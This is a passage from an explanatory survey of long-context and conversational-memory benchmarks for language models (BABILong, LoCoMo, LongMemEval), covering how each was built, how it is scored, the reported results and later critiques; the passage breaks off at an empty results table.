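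The planted facts are also easier to spot than facts in a real document would be, because a sentence like "Mary travelled to the hallway" stands out in a Victorian essay. Kuratov and colleagues acknowledge that the planted sentences are short and alike, and that a model can learn from the worked examples to tell them from the book. They chose books partly because novels also describe people going places and may have their own Mary, but most planted sentences are still recognizable by their style.

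### Small models that carry a memory

Kuratov and colleagues also trained some very small models on the tasks. A standard transformer, the design behind most language models, compares each token with every earlier one, which takes much more computation as the text grows. Their Recurrent Memory Transformer (RMT) reads 512 tokens at a time and passes only 16 memory tokens from each segment to the next. After 10 million tokens, or about 19,500 segments, it needs to have kept the answer in that memory.

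The researchers built RMT on GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model with 137 million parameters, and trained a separate copy for each task on 10,000 examples. Training began with one-segment texts and worked up to 32 segments, or 16,000 tokens. On QA1, RMT kept high accuracy up to 10 million tokens, over 600 times the length it had trained on. A variant called ARMT reached 50 million. RMT had learned to ignore the book's own text. Its memory barely changed while it read the book, but changed visibly when a planted sentence appeared.

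The record lengths are for QA1, which asks only where somebody is. The averages that Bulatov and colleagues report over all five tasks are much less impressive. In the table, "one per task" means that a separate copy of the model was trained on each task, and "one for all" means that a single copy was trained on ten tasks.

| System | No book text | 16K | 128K | 1M | 10M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
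| GPT-4, no special training | 87 | 64 | 36 | – | – |
| Llama 3 (8B) with RAG, no special training | 48 | 45 | 45 | 39 | 37 |
| Mamba (130M), one per task | 98 | 99 | 93 | – | – |
| RMT (137M), one per task | 99 | 86 | 59 | 43 | 34 |
| RMT (137M), one for all | 98 | 77 | 33 | 23 | 23 |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B), one for all | 94 | 82 | 10 | – | – |

At 10 million tokens, the specially trained RMT averaged 34%, about twice what guessing would give. A Llama model with ordinary retrieval and no training on the puzzles got 37%. Mamba, another recurrent design, did far better at 128,000 tokens, but its software was too slow to run on longer inputs.

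For the "one for all" RMT in the table, Bulatov and colleagues put the question before the text as well as after it. This raised its average on texts of up to 32,000 tokens from 75% to 87%, because the model could use the question to pick out relevant facts as it read. An assistant that has to remember past conversations wouldn't have this advantage, since it may hear about a user's allergy months before a question makes it relevant.

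The small models also learned only narrow skills. Bulatov and colleagues trained RMT on one task and tested it on the others, using texts of only 512 tokens. The copy trained on QA1 got 99% on QA1, 24% on QA2 and 0% on QA3. A copy trained on six other tasks got 7% on QA3. When they changed the names of the people, objects and places, copies trained on a single task lost accuracy, while a copy trained on ten tasks, with the question only at the end, lost almost none. Kuratov and colleagues had already warned that bAbI has few names and objects, so a trained model can quickly learn which words mark a planted sentence.

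Larger models show a similar pattern. After training on 1,000 QA1 examples, GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B both scored above 90% on QA1. GPT-3.5 also improved on the other four tasks, but Mistral got worse at them. Results from trained models show that a model can learn these puzzles and that a small memory can retain one kind of fact across a very long text, but they are poor evidence that the model can read an unfamiliar long document.

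### BABILong since 2024

Researchers who design models with built-in memory soon adopted the benchmark. *Titans* (2025) adds a module that keeps learning while the model reads, updating its own weights to store surprising tokens and gradually forget old ones. After training on BABILong, a small Titans model beat GPT-4 and a Llama model with retrieval and about 70 times as many parameters. The scores for the other models come from Kuratov and colleagues, and the large models had seen only a few examples in the prompt, so the result compares a model trained for the task with general-purpose ones. *Nested Learning* (2025) also compares small models trained on BABILong with large models that were not. *Titans Revisited* (2025), an independent attempt to rebuild the Titans design, tried several versions of some components because the original description was ambiguous.

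*ATLAS* (2025) makes a fairer comparison because it trains its own design under the same set-up as Titans. The two score about the same up to a million tokens, but at 10 million Titans' score drops while ATLAS stays above 80%. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) further trains a Mamba-2 model that had been trained on 2,000-token texts, starting each text with the memory left over from a different text instead of a blank memory. The model then gets reasonable BABILong scores up to 256,000 tokens.

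BABILong also exposes designs that cut too much computation. *STILL* (2026) replaces most of the attention in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with an approximation that takes less computation, and keeps only 256 tokens in full. On QA1 the model scores 100% on the bare story, 45% at 1,000 tokens and 10% at 4,000, which is worse than guessing. The two rival methods tested score 3% and 1% at 4,000 tokens.

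*Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (Mehta, Yin and Durrett, 2026) provides the best evidence for separating reasoning from length. It used only QA3. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, with no special training, scored 20% on the bare stories and 19% at 128,000 tokens. The model was already close to guessing on the bare stories, so length doesn't explain its low score at 128,000 tokens.

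They then trained it on 4,000 examples no longer than 8,000 tokens. After ordinary training, it scored 95% on the bare stories, 90% at 64,000 tokens, and 63% at 128,000. So most of the original failure came from being unable to do the puzzle, and length became the main problem only near 128,000 tokens. A model labels each token with its position in the text, and short training texts don't reach the high position numbers. Mehta and colleagues therefore give the tokens of short training texts position numbers drawn from a much longer range, and raise the upper limit as training goes on. With this change, the model scored 84% at 128,000 tokens.

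The gains on real documents were much smaller. On LongBench v2, whose questions have four options, the same method raised Qwen2.5-7B's average from 34% to 41% on texts of 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. The method had only 116 training examples for LongBench v2, compared with 4,000 for BABILong, which may explain some of the difference.

No developer of a frontier model seems to have published a BABILong score for its 2025 or 2026 models. The newest models in the results files of Kuratov and colleagues' public leaderboard, such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen2, are from mid-2024. Stanford's AIMS database, which holds answers to BABILong questions from 83 models and systems, marks the benchmark as saturated, meaning that top scores are too close to the maximum to tell the best models apart. It gives no reason, but the label may reflect the easier tasks, since the median model had already reached 99% on the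 bare QA1 stories in 2024. Mehta and colleagues still describe QA3 as challenging, but the models they tested have only 7 to 14 billion parameters.

The 10–20% figure is therefore best read as a result for 2024 models, measured mostly on QA1. Later work with trained models shows that these puzzles can be solved at 128,000 tokens and beyond, but it doesn't show what the figure would be for a frontier model without such training.

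Other tests suggest that length still hurts frontier models when an answer depends on many parts of the text. In *Oolong* (2025), models classify many small pieces of a text and combine the results. Gemini 3 Pro scored 91% at 8,000 tokens and 62% at 128,000, and GPT-5 fell from 86% to 46%. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) separates difficulty from length, which BABILong confuses, by keeping its synthetic texts at 128,000 tokens and making the questions harder. Several frontier models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, did well on the easier settings, but all their scores fell sharply as the questions got harder.

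## LoCoMo, 2024: questions about months of simulated conversation

RULER and BABILong surround a few planted lines with unrelated text. A long conversation between two people has much less filler, and a remark about a sister or a job may matter months later. On 27 February 2024, some weeks before RULER appeared, Maharana and colleagues released LoCoMo to test whether models can follow such conversations. Its final version averages 16,618 tokens per conversation over 27 sessions, compared with about 1,200 tokens over four sessions in Multi-Session Chat, an earlier collection.

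Maharana and colleagues generated the conversations with language models, because collecting months of real ones raises practical and legal problems.

### Two invented lives

Each conversation has two speakers, both played by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. For each speaker, the model expands four or five sentences of description from the Multi-Session Chat dataset into a persona that may include an age, a job, relatives and habits.

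Another OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, then writes up to 25 dated events for that speaker, covering 6 to 12 months. It starts with three events and adds more in small batches, with each new event caused by something already on the timeline. For example, Jack wants to be a hotel manager, so he enrols in a hotel management course in July, and three months later he posts about it on social media.

The speakers talk in dated sessions. After each one, the model updates a running summary and turns the dialogue into short statements about each speaker, which Maharana and colleagues call observations (for example, "Melanie is busy with kids and work"). In the next session, a speaker's replies draw on the summary, any relevant observations, the persona, the session so far, and the events on the speaker's timeline since the last session. These events give the speakers something new to talk about.

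The simulated speakers also share photos, about 91 per conversation. To share one, the model writes a caption and reduces it to keywords, which a program uses to fetch a matching image from the web. An image-captioning model then describes the image to the other speaker, who reacts to it.

Human annotators then edited nearly 15% of the turns and removed or replaced about 19% of the images. In one conversation, a speaker's grandmother had sent a postcard from Paris, but the speaker later said they had bought it in an antique shop. The annotators changed the second line so that the grandmother got it from the shop. They also edited dialogue to match the timelines and deleted timeline events that never came up in the dialogue.

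### Three tasks

The first task is question answering, with five types of question. The examples below concern two friends, Caroline and Melanie. The temporal and open-domain questions come from the dataset, and the other three are illustrations based on their conversations.

| Type | Example | Right answer | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | What cause was Melanie's charity race for? | Mental health | 841 |
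| Multi-hop | What are Caroline's plans for the future? | A career in counselling, and adopting children | 282 |
| Temporal | When did Caroline go to the LGBTQ support group? | 7 May 2023 | 321 |
| Open-domain | Would Caroline be considered religious? | Somewhat, but not extremely religious | 96 |
| Adversarial | What cause was Caroline's charity race for? | None: Melanie ran the race | 446 |

A single-hop question can be answered from one session. The multi-hop example needs two, because Caroline talks about counselling on 8 May and about adoption on 25 May. To answer the temporal question, the model has to notice that Caroline said "yesterday" in a session dated 8 May. For an open-domain question, the model combines the conversation with general knowledge or a reasonable inference. An adversarial question has a false premise, and the model should recognize that the question has no answer.

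Each question comes with the identifiers of the turns that contain the evidence, so researchers can check whether a retriever found the right turns, or give those turns directly to the model as an oracle condition.

The second task is event summarization. The model summarizes what happened to a speaker in a given period, and the scorer breaks the summary into single facts and compares them with the speaker's timeline. GPT-4 Turbo did best, with 48.9 out of 100. Models typically lost details that the speakers had spread over several sessions. For example, Joanna had submitted her third screenplay, about loss, identity and connection, to a film contest, but the summary mentioned only a "recent screenplay". Models also took jokes seriously and attributed events to the wrong speaker.

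In the third task, multimodal dialogue generation, the model writes the next turn of the conversation, including any image. Maharana and colleagues give the example of a speaker who has recently been injured, whose next conversations should be about recovering rather than an adventurous outing. They trained three versions of a small model, MiniGPT-5, on 50 unedited conversations. Adding five retrieved observations to the earlier dialogue raised the model's score for relevance to the reference turn from 54.2 to 55.8.

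Later work almost always runs only the question answering. For example, the version of *LoCoMo* in the EvalScope evaluation toolkit leaves out the other two tasks. This is probably because short answers are much easier to grade than a summary or a line of dialogue. But only the third task, dialogue generation, required a model to use a remembered fact without being asked for it. It was a crude test, since a sensible reply could still differ from the reference turn.

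### Fifty conversations or ten

Published descriptions of LoCoMo disagree about its size because there were two versions. The first had 50 conversations, averaging about 300 turns and 9,000 tokens, with up to 35 sessions. The version that Adyasha Maharana and colleagues presented at the ACL conference in August 2024 has 10 conversations, averaging 588 turns and about 16,600 tokens, with up to 32 sessions. Maharana explained in the GitHub thread *Evaluation Benchmark Details* (2024) that the team had kept the longest of the 50 conversations and released those with annotations.

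The old numbers persist partly because the project page by Maharana and colleagues still gives them. *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026) describes 50 conversations with roughly 200 questions each, which would make about 10,000 questions, but the release has 1,986. *HyMem* (2026) gives the average length as both 9,000 and 26,000 tokens in the same sentence. The larger figure may include more than the dialogue. EvalScope's prompts, which add session dates and image captions, average about 94,000 characters, or roughly 23,500 tokens at four characters per token.

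Most papers now use 1,540 questions, leaving out the 446 adversarial ones. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) calls this the canonical protocol. More than half of these questions, 841, are single-hop. Only 96 are open-domain, so each one is worth about a point of that category's score. *REMem* (2026) notes that questions needing several sessions make up only 14.2% of the full set, a small share for a benchmark of long-term memory. Penfield Labs' *We audited LoCoMo* (2026) counts 99 faulty reference answers among the 1,540.

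The category labels can also mislead. The ACL paper lists the types in the order used in the table above, but the released file numbers them differently, with 1 for multi-hop, 2 for temporal, 3 for open-domain and 4 for single-hop. *Goal-Directed Search Outperforms Goal-Agnostic Memory Compression in Long-Context Memory Tasks* (2025) documents the mismatch. Anyone who applies the paper's order to the file will report the 282 multi-hop questions as single-hop, and Tanguturi (2026) makes this mistake in *ATANT v1.1*. The number of questions beside a score is a more reliable way to identify the category than the label. Labels for individual questions also vary. The question about whether Caroline is religious looks open-domain, but *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory* (2026) labels it multi-hop.

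### Why the adversarial questions disappeared

*Goal-Directed Search* drops the adversarial questions because they have no reference answers. Tanguturi found that 444 of the 446 have an empty answer field, which is deliberate because the model is supposed to refuse. Tanguturi also found that a scoring script distributed with the memory system Mem0 marks every reply to a question with an empty answer as wrong, even a correct refusal. The official rules, which EvalScope follows, check for a refusal instead.

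*Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* gives two other reasons for excluding these questions: most of the rival systems do not support them, and they mainly test whether a system can spot an unanswerable question. *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) excludes them because they are not part of the standard setting for comparing memory systems.

The second reason is weak, because an assistant that invents a charity race for Caroline has a faulty memory of her even if it answers other questions correctly. *REMem* therefore keeps the adversarial questions as a test of refusal and hallucination. *H-Mem+* (2026) averages over the 1,540 factual questions and reports correct refusals separately, which is a sensible compromise.

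### Scoring by shared words

Maharana and colleagues scored the answers with token-overlap F1, which counts the words a reply shares with the reference answer. Precision is the share of the reply's words that appear in the reference. Recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the reply. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the question "What pets does Melanie have?", the reference answer is "Two cats and a dog". The scorer first lowercases the text and removes punctuation and small words. If it drops "a" and "and", the words "two", "cats" and "dog" remain.

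Suppose a model correctly replies, "Melanie has three pets, a dog and a pair of cats." Eight words remain after "a" and "and" are removed, and two of them, "dog" and "cats", match the three-word reference. Precision is 2/8, recall is 2/3, and F1 is 0.36. If another model incorrectly replies, "Two cats and a bird," two of its three remaining words match. Its precision and recall are both 2/3, so its F1 is 0.67, almost twice that of the correct reply.

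Dates have the same problem. If the reference is "7 May 2023", the wrong answer "8 May 2023" also gets 0.67.

Maharana and colleagues tried to limit this weakness by taking the reference answers from the speakers' own words where they could, and by prompting models for a short phrase in the exact words of the conversation. This helps with names and places, but less with questions that call for judgement, such as the one about religion.

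The choice between an LLM judge and F1 has a large effect on the overall benchmark score. In *AMA*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o mini the full conversations and graded the same answers both ways. It scored 71.7% with the judge and 45.8 with F1. In *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* the two measures differ by 27.5 points. A judge can be too generous, so some of the extra points may be undeserved. Either way, scores from the two measures aren't comparable. Gadzhiev and Kislov (2026) make this comparison in *Synthius-Mem* when they conclude that their memory system's 94.4% accuracy exceeds the human score of 87.9, which is an F1 score.

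### What the models scored in 2024

Maharana and colleagues compared three set-ups. In the first, the model saw only the last few thousand tokens of the conversation. In the second, it had a longer window, which could hold the whole conversation for GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.0 Pro. In the third, GPT-3.5 Turbo used RAG over dialogue turns, observations or session summaries. The last column below leaves out the adversarial questions and weights the other four types by their number of questions.

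| System | Single-hop | Temporal | Adversarial | All types | Without adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 95.1 | 92.6 | 89.4 | 87.9 | 91.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, whole conversation | 72.3 | 51.4 | 15.7 | 51.6 | 62.0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, whole conversation | 70.7 | 26.9 | 2.5 | 42.8 | 54.4 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro, whole conversation | 62.4 | 34.2 | 5.2 | 39.1 | 48.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, 16,000 tokens | 52.6 | 24.3 | 14.8 | 35.9 | 42.0 |
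| GPT-3.5 Turbo, 4,000 tokens | 23.8 | 15.6 | 34.8 | 23.9 | 20.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, 5 observations | 54.3 | 40.7 | 32.5 | 43.3 | 46.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 turns | 60.1 | 36.9 | 9.9 | 40.5 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3 (70B), 4,000 tokens | 17.0 | 12.0 | 80.0 | 30.1 | 15.7 |

The best system was 36 points behind humans overall and 41 behind on temporal questions. The published human total is 87.9, but weighting the five human scores by the number of questions gives 91.1. The same calculation reproduces the published total for every model in the table. The 87.9 may be left over from the first version.

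That version's main figures also differ. The project page reports that long context and retrieval improved scores by 22 to 66%, but that models still trailed humans by 56%, and by 73% on temporal reasoning. The ACL paper, which uses the ten longest conversations and newer models such as Llama 3 and Claude 3 Sonnet, reports gains of 12 to 20% and a gap of 36%. Both sets of figures are still cited as LoCoMo's result, but both are out of date, since every model in the table dates from 2024 or earlier.

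With more context, models got better at answering questions but worse at declining those the conversation couldn't answer. As GPT-3.5 Turbo's window grew from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, its single-hop score more than doubled, but its adversarial score fell from 34.8 to 14.8. The models were especially prone to crediting one friend with something the other had done. For example, a model with the whole conversation in its context, asked about a race Caroline never ran, can find Melanie's race and answer with that.

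The high adversarial scores at 4,000 tokens do not show good judgement, though, because a model can't be misled by the race if its context doesn't include it. A program that refused every question would score about 22.5 on the full benchmark, higher than two of the models Maharana and colleagues tested, Mistral 7B (18.7) and Llama 2 70B (18.4).

Their advice on retrieval also depends on the adversarial questions. They conclude that retrieval works best when the system stores the conversation as observations. This holds on all 1,986 questions, where five observations score 43.3 and the best result with dialogue turns is 41.0. But on the 1,540 questions that most papers now use, which exclude the adversarial ones, 50 turns score 49.3 and the best result with observations is 47.1. Observations still use fewer tokens, about 100 for five observations compared with about 1,500 for 50 turns.

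The model could still answer wrongly when the retriever had found the evidence. Retrieving 50 turns instead of five raised the share of the evidence that reached the model from 56.7% to 82.7%, but the model's score on the answerable questions rose by less than six points. Session summaries did worse. With ten of them, the retriever found the right session 84.7% of the time, but the model scored only 32.0 overall. A summary averages 132 tokens for a session of about 22 turns, so it often left out the detail needed to answer the question.

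## LongMemEval, October 2024: five memory abilities of a chat assistant

In LoCoMo, two friends tell each other about their lives. People ask an assistant for help with something like a résumé or a recipe, and mention facts about themselves along the way. In October 2024, Wu and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Tencent released LongMemEval to test memory for conversations of this kind. They also wanted to cover what the assistant itself said and facts that have changed since the user first mentioned them, both of which LoCoMo leaves out.

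### What one item contains

Each of the 500 items has four parts, (S, q, t_q, a):

- S is the history, a list of sessions with their dates, [(t₁, S₁), (t₂, S₂), ..., (t_N, S_N)], from earliest to latest. A session is a series of rounds, and a round is one message from the user and the assistant's reply.
- q is the question that the user asks when the sessions are over.
- t_q is the date of the question, which is later than t_N. A system needs it to work out what "last month" means.
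- a is the right answer. It is usually a short phrase, but for an open-ended question it is a description of the reply the user would want.

The system receives the sessions one at a time and the question only at the end, so a memory system has to select what to store before it has the question.

The sessions that contain the evidence are the needles, and unrelated chats make up the haystack. As in RULER, a program can lengthen the haystack without changing the question. But each needle is a whole conversation in the same format as the filler, so it doesn't stand out the way a magic number does in an essay about startups.

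LongMemEval supplies a separate history for each question, whereas LoCoMo asks all its questions about ten conversations, as *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026) points out. The separate histories make LongMemEval expensive to run. At about 115,000 tokens per history, a memory system has to process about 57 million tokens to answer 500 questions.

### Five abilities and seven question types

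Wu and colleagues define five abilities. Information extraction is recalling a specific detail that the user or the assistant mentioned. Multi-session reasoning is combining details from several sessions, for example to count or compare things. Knowledge updating is noticing that something about the user has changed. Temporal reasoning is using both the dates of sessions and the times mentioned in them. Abstention is saying "I don't know" when the history doesn't contain the answer.

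LongMemEval tests the five abilities with seven question types, because information extraction has separate types for the user's statements and the assistant's, and another type asks for a reply that suits the user's preferences. The examples in the table come from Wu and colleagues, with some wording shortened.

| Question type | Earlier in the history | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
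| Single-session, user | The user listens to audiobooks on a 45-minute commute | How long is my commute to work? | 45 minutes each way |
| Single-session, assistant | The assistant recommends Roscioli for a romantic dinner | Which romantic restaurant in Rome did you recommend? | Roscioli |
| Single-session, preference | The user asks for a flash that fits a Sony A7R IV | Can you suggest accessories that complement my photography setup? | Accessories that work with Sony cameras |
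| Multi-session | Separate chats mention a Korg piano, an electric guitar, an acoustic guitar and a drum set | How many musical instruments do I currently own? | 4 |
| Knowledge update | A family trip to Hawaii, then a later one to Paris | Where did I go on my most recent family trip? | Paris |
| Temporal reasoning | A museum visit with a friend on 22 January, then museum visits without the friend | (on 25 June) How many months since my last museum visit with a friend? | 5 |
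| Abstention | The user has a 10-gallon and a 20-gallon fish tank | How many fish are there in my 30-gallon tank? | The user never mentioned a 30-gallon tank |

The researchers made the 30 abstention questions by adding a false premise to questions of the other types. Papers therefore often report six question types, with the abstention questions spread among them.

### How the researchers built an item

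Wu and colleagues began with a list of 164 user attributes in five groups: demographic information, lifestyle, situation, life events and belongings. For each attribute, Meta's Llama 3 70B wrote a paragraph about an imaginary user. The paragraph for "occupation" describes a digital marketing specialist at a firm called TechSavvy, who works 40 hours a week on average and up to 50 in peak campaign seasons.

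A language model then proposed questions and answers based on the paragraph. Most were poor, so people rewrote or rejected them, keeping about 5% of the roughly 1,000 proposed for each question type. The question from this paragraph is how many hours the user works in a typical week during peak campaign seasons, and the answer is 50.

Next, the annotators split the answer into two evidence statements: the user works an average of 40 hours a week, and the hours increase by 10 in peak seasons. Neither statement contains the total of 50, so a system has to find both and add them.

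Each statement gets its own session, in which one copy of Llama plays the user and another plays the assistant for up to ten rounds. The prompt tells the copy playing the user to ask for help with something and to reveal the fact indirectly, in a message of one or two sentences with no thanks or enthusiasm. In this case, the user wants help with a résumé and a LinkedIn profile for a job search, and mentions the extra ten hours as evidence of an ability to adapt to changing workloads.

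People then checked that every session contained its fact and no other evidence and that it sounded natural, editing about 70% of the sessions. The whole dataset took about 400 hours of human work.

Finally, a program assembles the history by mixing the evidence sessions with filler sessions and giving each session a plausible date. The two sessions about working hours fall on 1 and 3 May, and the question comes on 20 May. Some questions need evidence from as many as six sessions. Half of the filler sessions are simulated chats about other attributes, a quarter come from ShareGPT and a quarter from UltraChat, two public collections of chats with AI assistants.

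LongMemEval has two standard sizes. LongMemEval-S has about 115,000 tokens of chat history per question, and LongMemEval-M has about 1.5 million tokens across 500 sessions. At the time, GPT-4o's context window could hold an S history but not an M history.

The program picks filler that doesn't contradict the evidence, which keeps the answers valid but makes the histories tidier than real ones. Someone who has used an assistant for two years may have mentioned an old job with different hours, a partner's hours and a plan to work less. The knowledge-update questions are the main place where an outdated fact competes with the right one. Each history also has only one user, so there is no equivalent of LoCoMo's confusions between Caroline and Melanie.

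### The judge

GPT-4o judges each reply as correct or incorrect, with instructions that depend on the question type. For temporal questions, it accepts answers that are off by one, such as 19 days when the answer is 18. For knowledge updates, a reply may mention the old fact as long as it gives the new one as the answer. For preferences, a reply can omit parts of the ideal reply's description if it recalls and uses the user's information correctly. For most other questions, a reply with only part of the answer is marked incorrect.

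To check the judge, Wu and colleagues took 30 questions of each of the seven types, collected answers from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, and compared the judge's verdicts with those of human experts. The judge agreed with the experts in 410 of 420 cases, which is the source of the "more than 97%" figure. It agreed in 112 of 120 cases on preferences and abstention, where replies are open-ended, and in 298 of 300 on the other five types.

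### What ChatGPT and other systems scored in August 2024

Two commercial assistants, ChatGPT and Coze, already kept notes about their users, but only when used through their websites. So Wu and colleagues had people type in the histories for 97 questions, message by message. They then asked each question in a new session, graded the reply and cleared the assistant's memory before the next question. To make this manageable, Wu and colleagues used histories of three to six sessions, about a tenth as long as those in LongMemEval-S.

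When GPT-4o read these short histories directly, it answered 91.8% of the questions correctly. ChatGPT, relying on its notes, scored 57.7% with the same model and 71.1% with the smaller GPT-4o mini. Coze scored 33.0% with GPT-4o and 24.7% with GPT-3.5.

Coze often didn't record facts that the user mentioned indirectly. ChatGPT usually recorded them at once, but as the conversation went on it shortened its notes and lost details. Questions that needed information from several sessions were the hardest for both. With GPT-4o, ChatGPT got 44.1% of these right and Coze 14.7%.

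With 97 questions, each score has a margin of error of up to about ten points either way. Chance may therefore explain part of the gap between ChatGPT's two models, but not the gap between reading the history and relying on notes. The study left out abstention and questions about the assistant's own statements, since neither product stored those. Both products have changed since, and these scores are now of historical interest.

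Wu and colleagues also tested models on LongMemEval-S by giving them the full chat history. GPT-4o scored 87.0% when given only the relevant sessions and 60.6% when given the whole history, a relative drop of 30%, which is the figure in the paper's abstract. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and the 8-billion-parameter version from 71.0% to 45.4%. *Agent Zero Memory* (August 2026), which describes a new memory system, reported 95.6% on LongMemEval.

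Searching the history recovered much of the lost accuracy. Mistral Nemo, a small open model, scored 28.6% when it read the whole history, 66.6% when it read search results and 68.6% when it read only the relevant sessions. GPT-4o scored 72.0% on LongMemEval-M when it read ten retrieved rounds, compared with a best score of 64.0% when it read the much shorter LongMemEval-S histories in full.

### Indexing, retrieval and reading

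Wu and colleagues divide a memory system's work into three stages. Indexing turns each session into items in a store. Retrieval searches the store when a question arrives. Reading uses a language model to answer from the retrieved items. Each item has a value, which is the text the model will read, and a key, which is the text the search compares with the question. The researchers varied one part at a time, mostly on LongMemEval-M.

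The value a system stores can be a whole session, a single round, or short facts and summaries that a model extracts from them. GPT-4o answered better from rounds than from sessions when it read about the same number of tokens, while Llama 3.1 8B did about equally well with both. Replacing the conversation with extracted facts or summaries made answers worse because details were lost, except that facts helped on multi-session questions. Wu and colleagues suspect that a list of short facts in the same style is easier to count and compare than passages from several chats. Llama's accuracy fell sharply beyond 3,000 retrieved tokens, while GPT-4o's was still improving at over 20,000.

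The simplest key is the value itself, so the search compares the question with the words of the round. But most of the words in a round about a résumé concern the résumé, and they may not match a question about a detail the user mentioned in passing. Adding extracted facts to the key, such as "the user works ten extra hours a week in peak seasons", gives the search a closer match. This raised the search's recall, a measure of how often it finds the evidence, from 69.2% to 78.4% for the top ten rounds, and GPT-4o's accuracy from 67.0% to 72.0%. Using the facts alone as the key made recall worse.

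Across all their settings, Wu and colleagues report average relative gains of 9.4% in recall and 5.4% in accuracy. Over the same results, accuracy rose by an average of about three percentage points.

Similarity search handles dates badly. "Which airline did I fly with the most in March and April?" resembles every chat about flying, whatever its date. So Wu and colleagues had a model infer a date range from the question and discarded everything outside it. They report that this raised recall on temporal questions by an average of 11.3% when each stored item was one round of conversation. Most of that average comes from one of four comparisons, where recall rose from 55.0% to 72.2%. In the other three, recall changed by less than four points, and in one of them it fell slightly.

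The method also needs a capable model to set the date range. For the question "Which seeds were started first, the tomatoes or the marigolds?", GPT-4o correctly set no range, but Llama 3.1 8B made up one covering the first ten days of March. A search limited to those dates would have missed any February chat about seeds. Recall was usually lower with Llama's ranges than with no ranges.

To test reading separately from search, Wu and colleagues gave the model only the sessions that contained the evidence. They formatted the sessions either as ordinary text or as JSON, a format with labelled fields. They also compared an instruction to answer directly with one called Chain-of-Note, which told the model to first write down the relevant information from each session and then reason from its notes.

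Given the same evidence, GPT-4o scored as much as 10 points higher with the best combination than with the worst. JSON helped consistently only when the model also took notes. In the test on whole histories, notes raised GPT-4o from 87.0% to 92.4% on the relevant sessions and the larger Llama 3.1 from 74.4% to 84.8%, but did not help the 8-billion-parameter version. But when the larger Llama read all 115,000 tokens, taking notes lowered its score from 33.4% to 28.6%.

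### Right evidence, wrong answer

These results are an early sign that finding a fact and using it are separate problems. Wu and colleagues found the same thing when they sorted the errors of their best design. In 15% to 19% of all cases, depending on the model, the search returned the right evidence but the model answered incorrectly. These cases made up 40% to 50% of the errors, and the share was higher for weaker models.

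When a model answered correctly, the search had found all the evidence about 90% of the time. Most of the exceptions were knowledge-update questions in which the search found the new fact but not the old one, which the model didn't need, so models rarely got the right answer by guessing.

But these errors differ from the error in the macaron recipe with almond flour, because a LongMemEval question makes clear which facts matter. A model asked how many instruments the user owns can look for instruments, but may still miss the drum set.

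The preference questions come closest to an indirect request. The photographer asks for accessories, and a good reply has to take the Sony camera into account without being told to. But the request includes the words "my photography setup", and a search for them would probably find the right chat. Asking what to pack for a weekend of birdwatching would have been a harder test because it doesn't mention photography.

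The preference questions also give credit only for using what the system knows. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of when a preference should affect a reply, is based on the observation that a correctly retrieved preference may not suit the current request. LongMemEval's judge checks whether a reply uses the user's information correctly, so an assistant would lose no points for mentioning the Sony in every conversation.

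*Beyond Recall* (2026) makes the broader criticism that every LongMemEval answer is a fact somebody literally said in the conversation. This is not quite right, because nobody says in any session that the marketing specialist works 50 hours, and the answer to a preference question describes a good reply. But its main point is right, since no question asks a system to use a user's past behaviour to predict what they would do in a new situation.

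*HEAMS* (2026) compares six memory systems on several benchmarks. On those that test recall, including LoCoMo and LongMemEval, every system scored at least 14 points above a model with no memory. On Evo-Memory, which tests whether an agent can use experience from earlier tasks to solve new ones, none gained more than 1.33 points. The baseline probably explains part of the contrast. A model without memory can't know how long somebody's commute is, but it can often solve a new task unaided, so memory has less to add.

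### LongMemEval-V2, May 2026: memory of a workplace

*LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tests memory of this kind of experience instead of facts about a user. Its histories are made up of trajectories rather than chats. A trajectory is a record of an agent carrying out tasks on a website, with a screenshot and a text description of each page and the action the agent took there. The paper compares this experience to what an experienced colleague knows about how a particular company's software behaves.

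The trajectories come from WebArena and WorkArena, two sets of tasks for web agents, and cover a shopping site, its administration pages, a discussion forum and ServiceNow, a system that companies use for internal requests. The team collected 1,540 of them, with an average of 28 pages each. Slightly over half end in success, and many questions can only be answered from the failures. The 451 questions, all written by people, cover five abilities:

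- **Static state recall** is knowing what is on a page. One question asks for the mandatory fields on the forum's form for new posts (title and forum).
- **Dynamic state tracking** is knowing what an action changes. One question asks which two links appear when a shopper narrows a list to a price range ("Remove This Item" and "Clear All").
- **Workflow knowledge** is knowing the steps of a common task.
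- **Environment gotchas** are recurring problems that are peculiar to the site. In these questions, an inexperienced worker sends a message with a screenshot, and the reply has to explain what is going wrong.
- **Premise awareness** is recognizing that a question assumes something that is true of other sites but not of this one.

Models have learned about the public versions of this software in training, so the team kept only questions that at least two of four leading models got wrong, and rewrote or dropped the rest. Without the history, the best of seven models, Kimi K2.5, scored 14.1% on the questions that had a valid premise.

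In the smaller version of the benchmark, each history has 100 trajectories and about 25 million tokens. In the larger version, each has about 500 trajectories and 115 million tokens, roughly 75 times the length of LongMemEval-M. Answering a question requires an average of 1.4 trajectories.

A memory system must support Insert, which adds one trajectory to the store, and Query, which takes the question and returns up to 200,000 tokens of text and images selected as relevant. The same small model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, then answers from this material for every system, so differences in score come from what each system returned. A program checks answers that have a fixed form, and GPT-5.2 judges the answers about gotchas and false premises. The results also include the time each query takes.

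| Memory system | 25M tokens | 115M tokens | Seconds per query (25M) |
|---|---|---|---|
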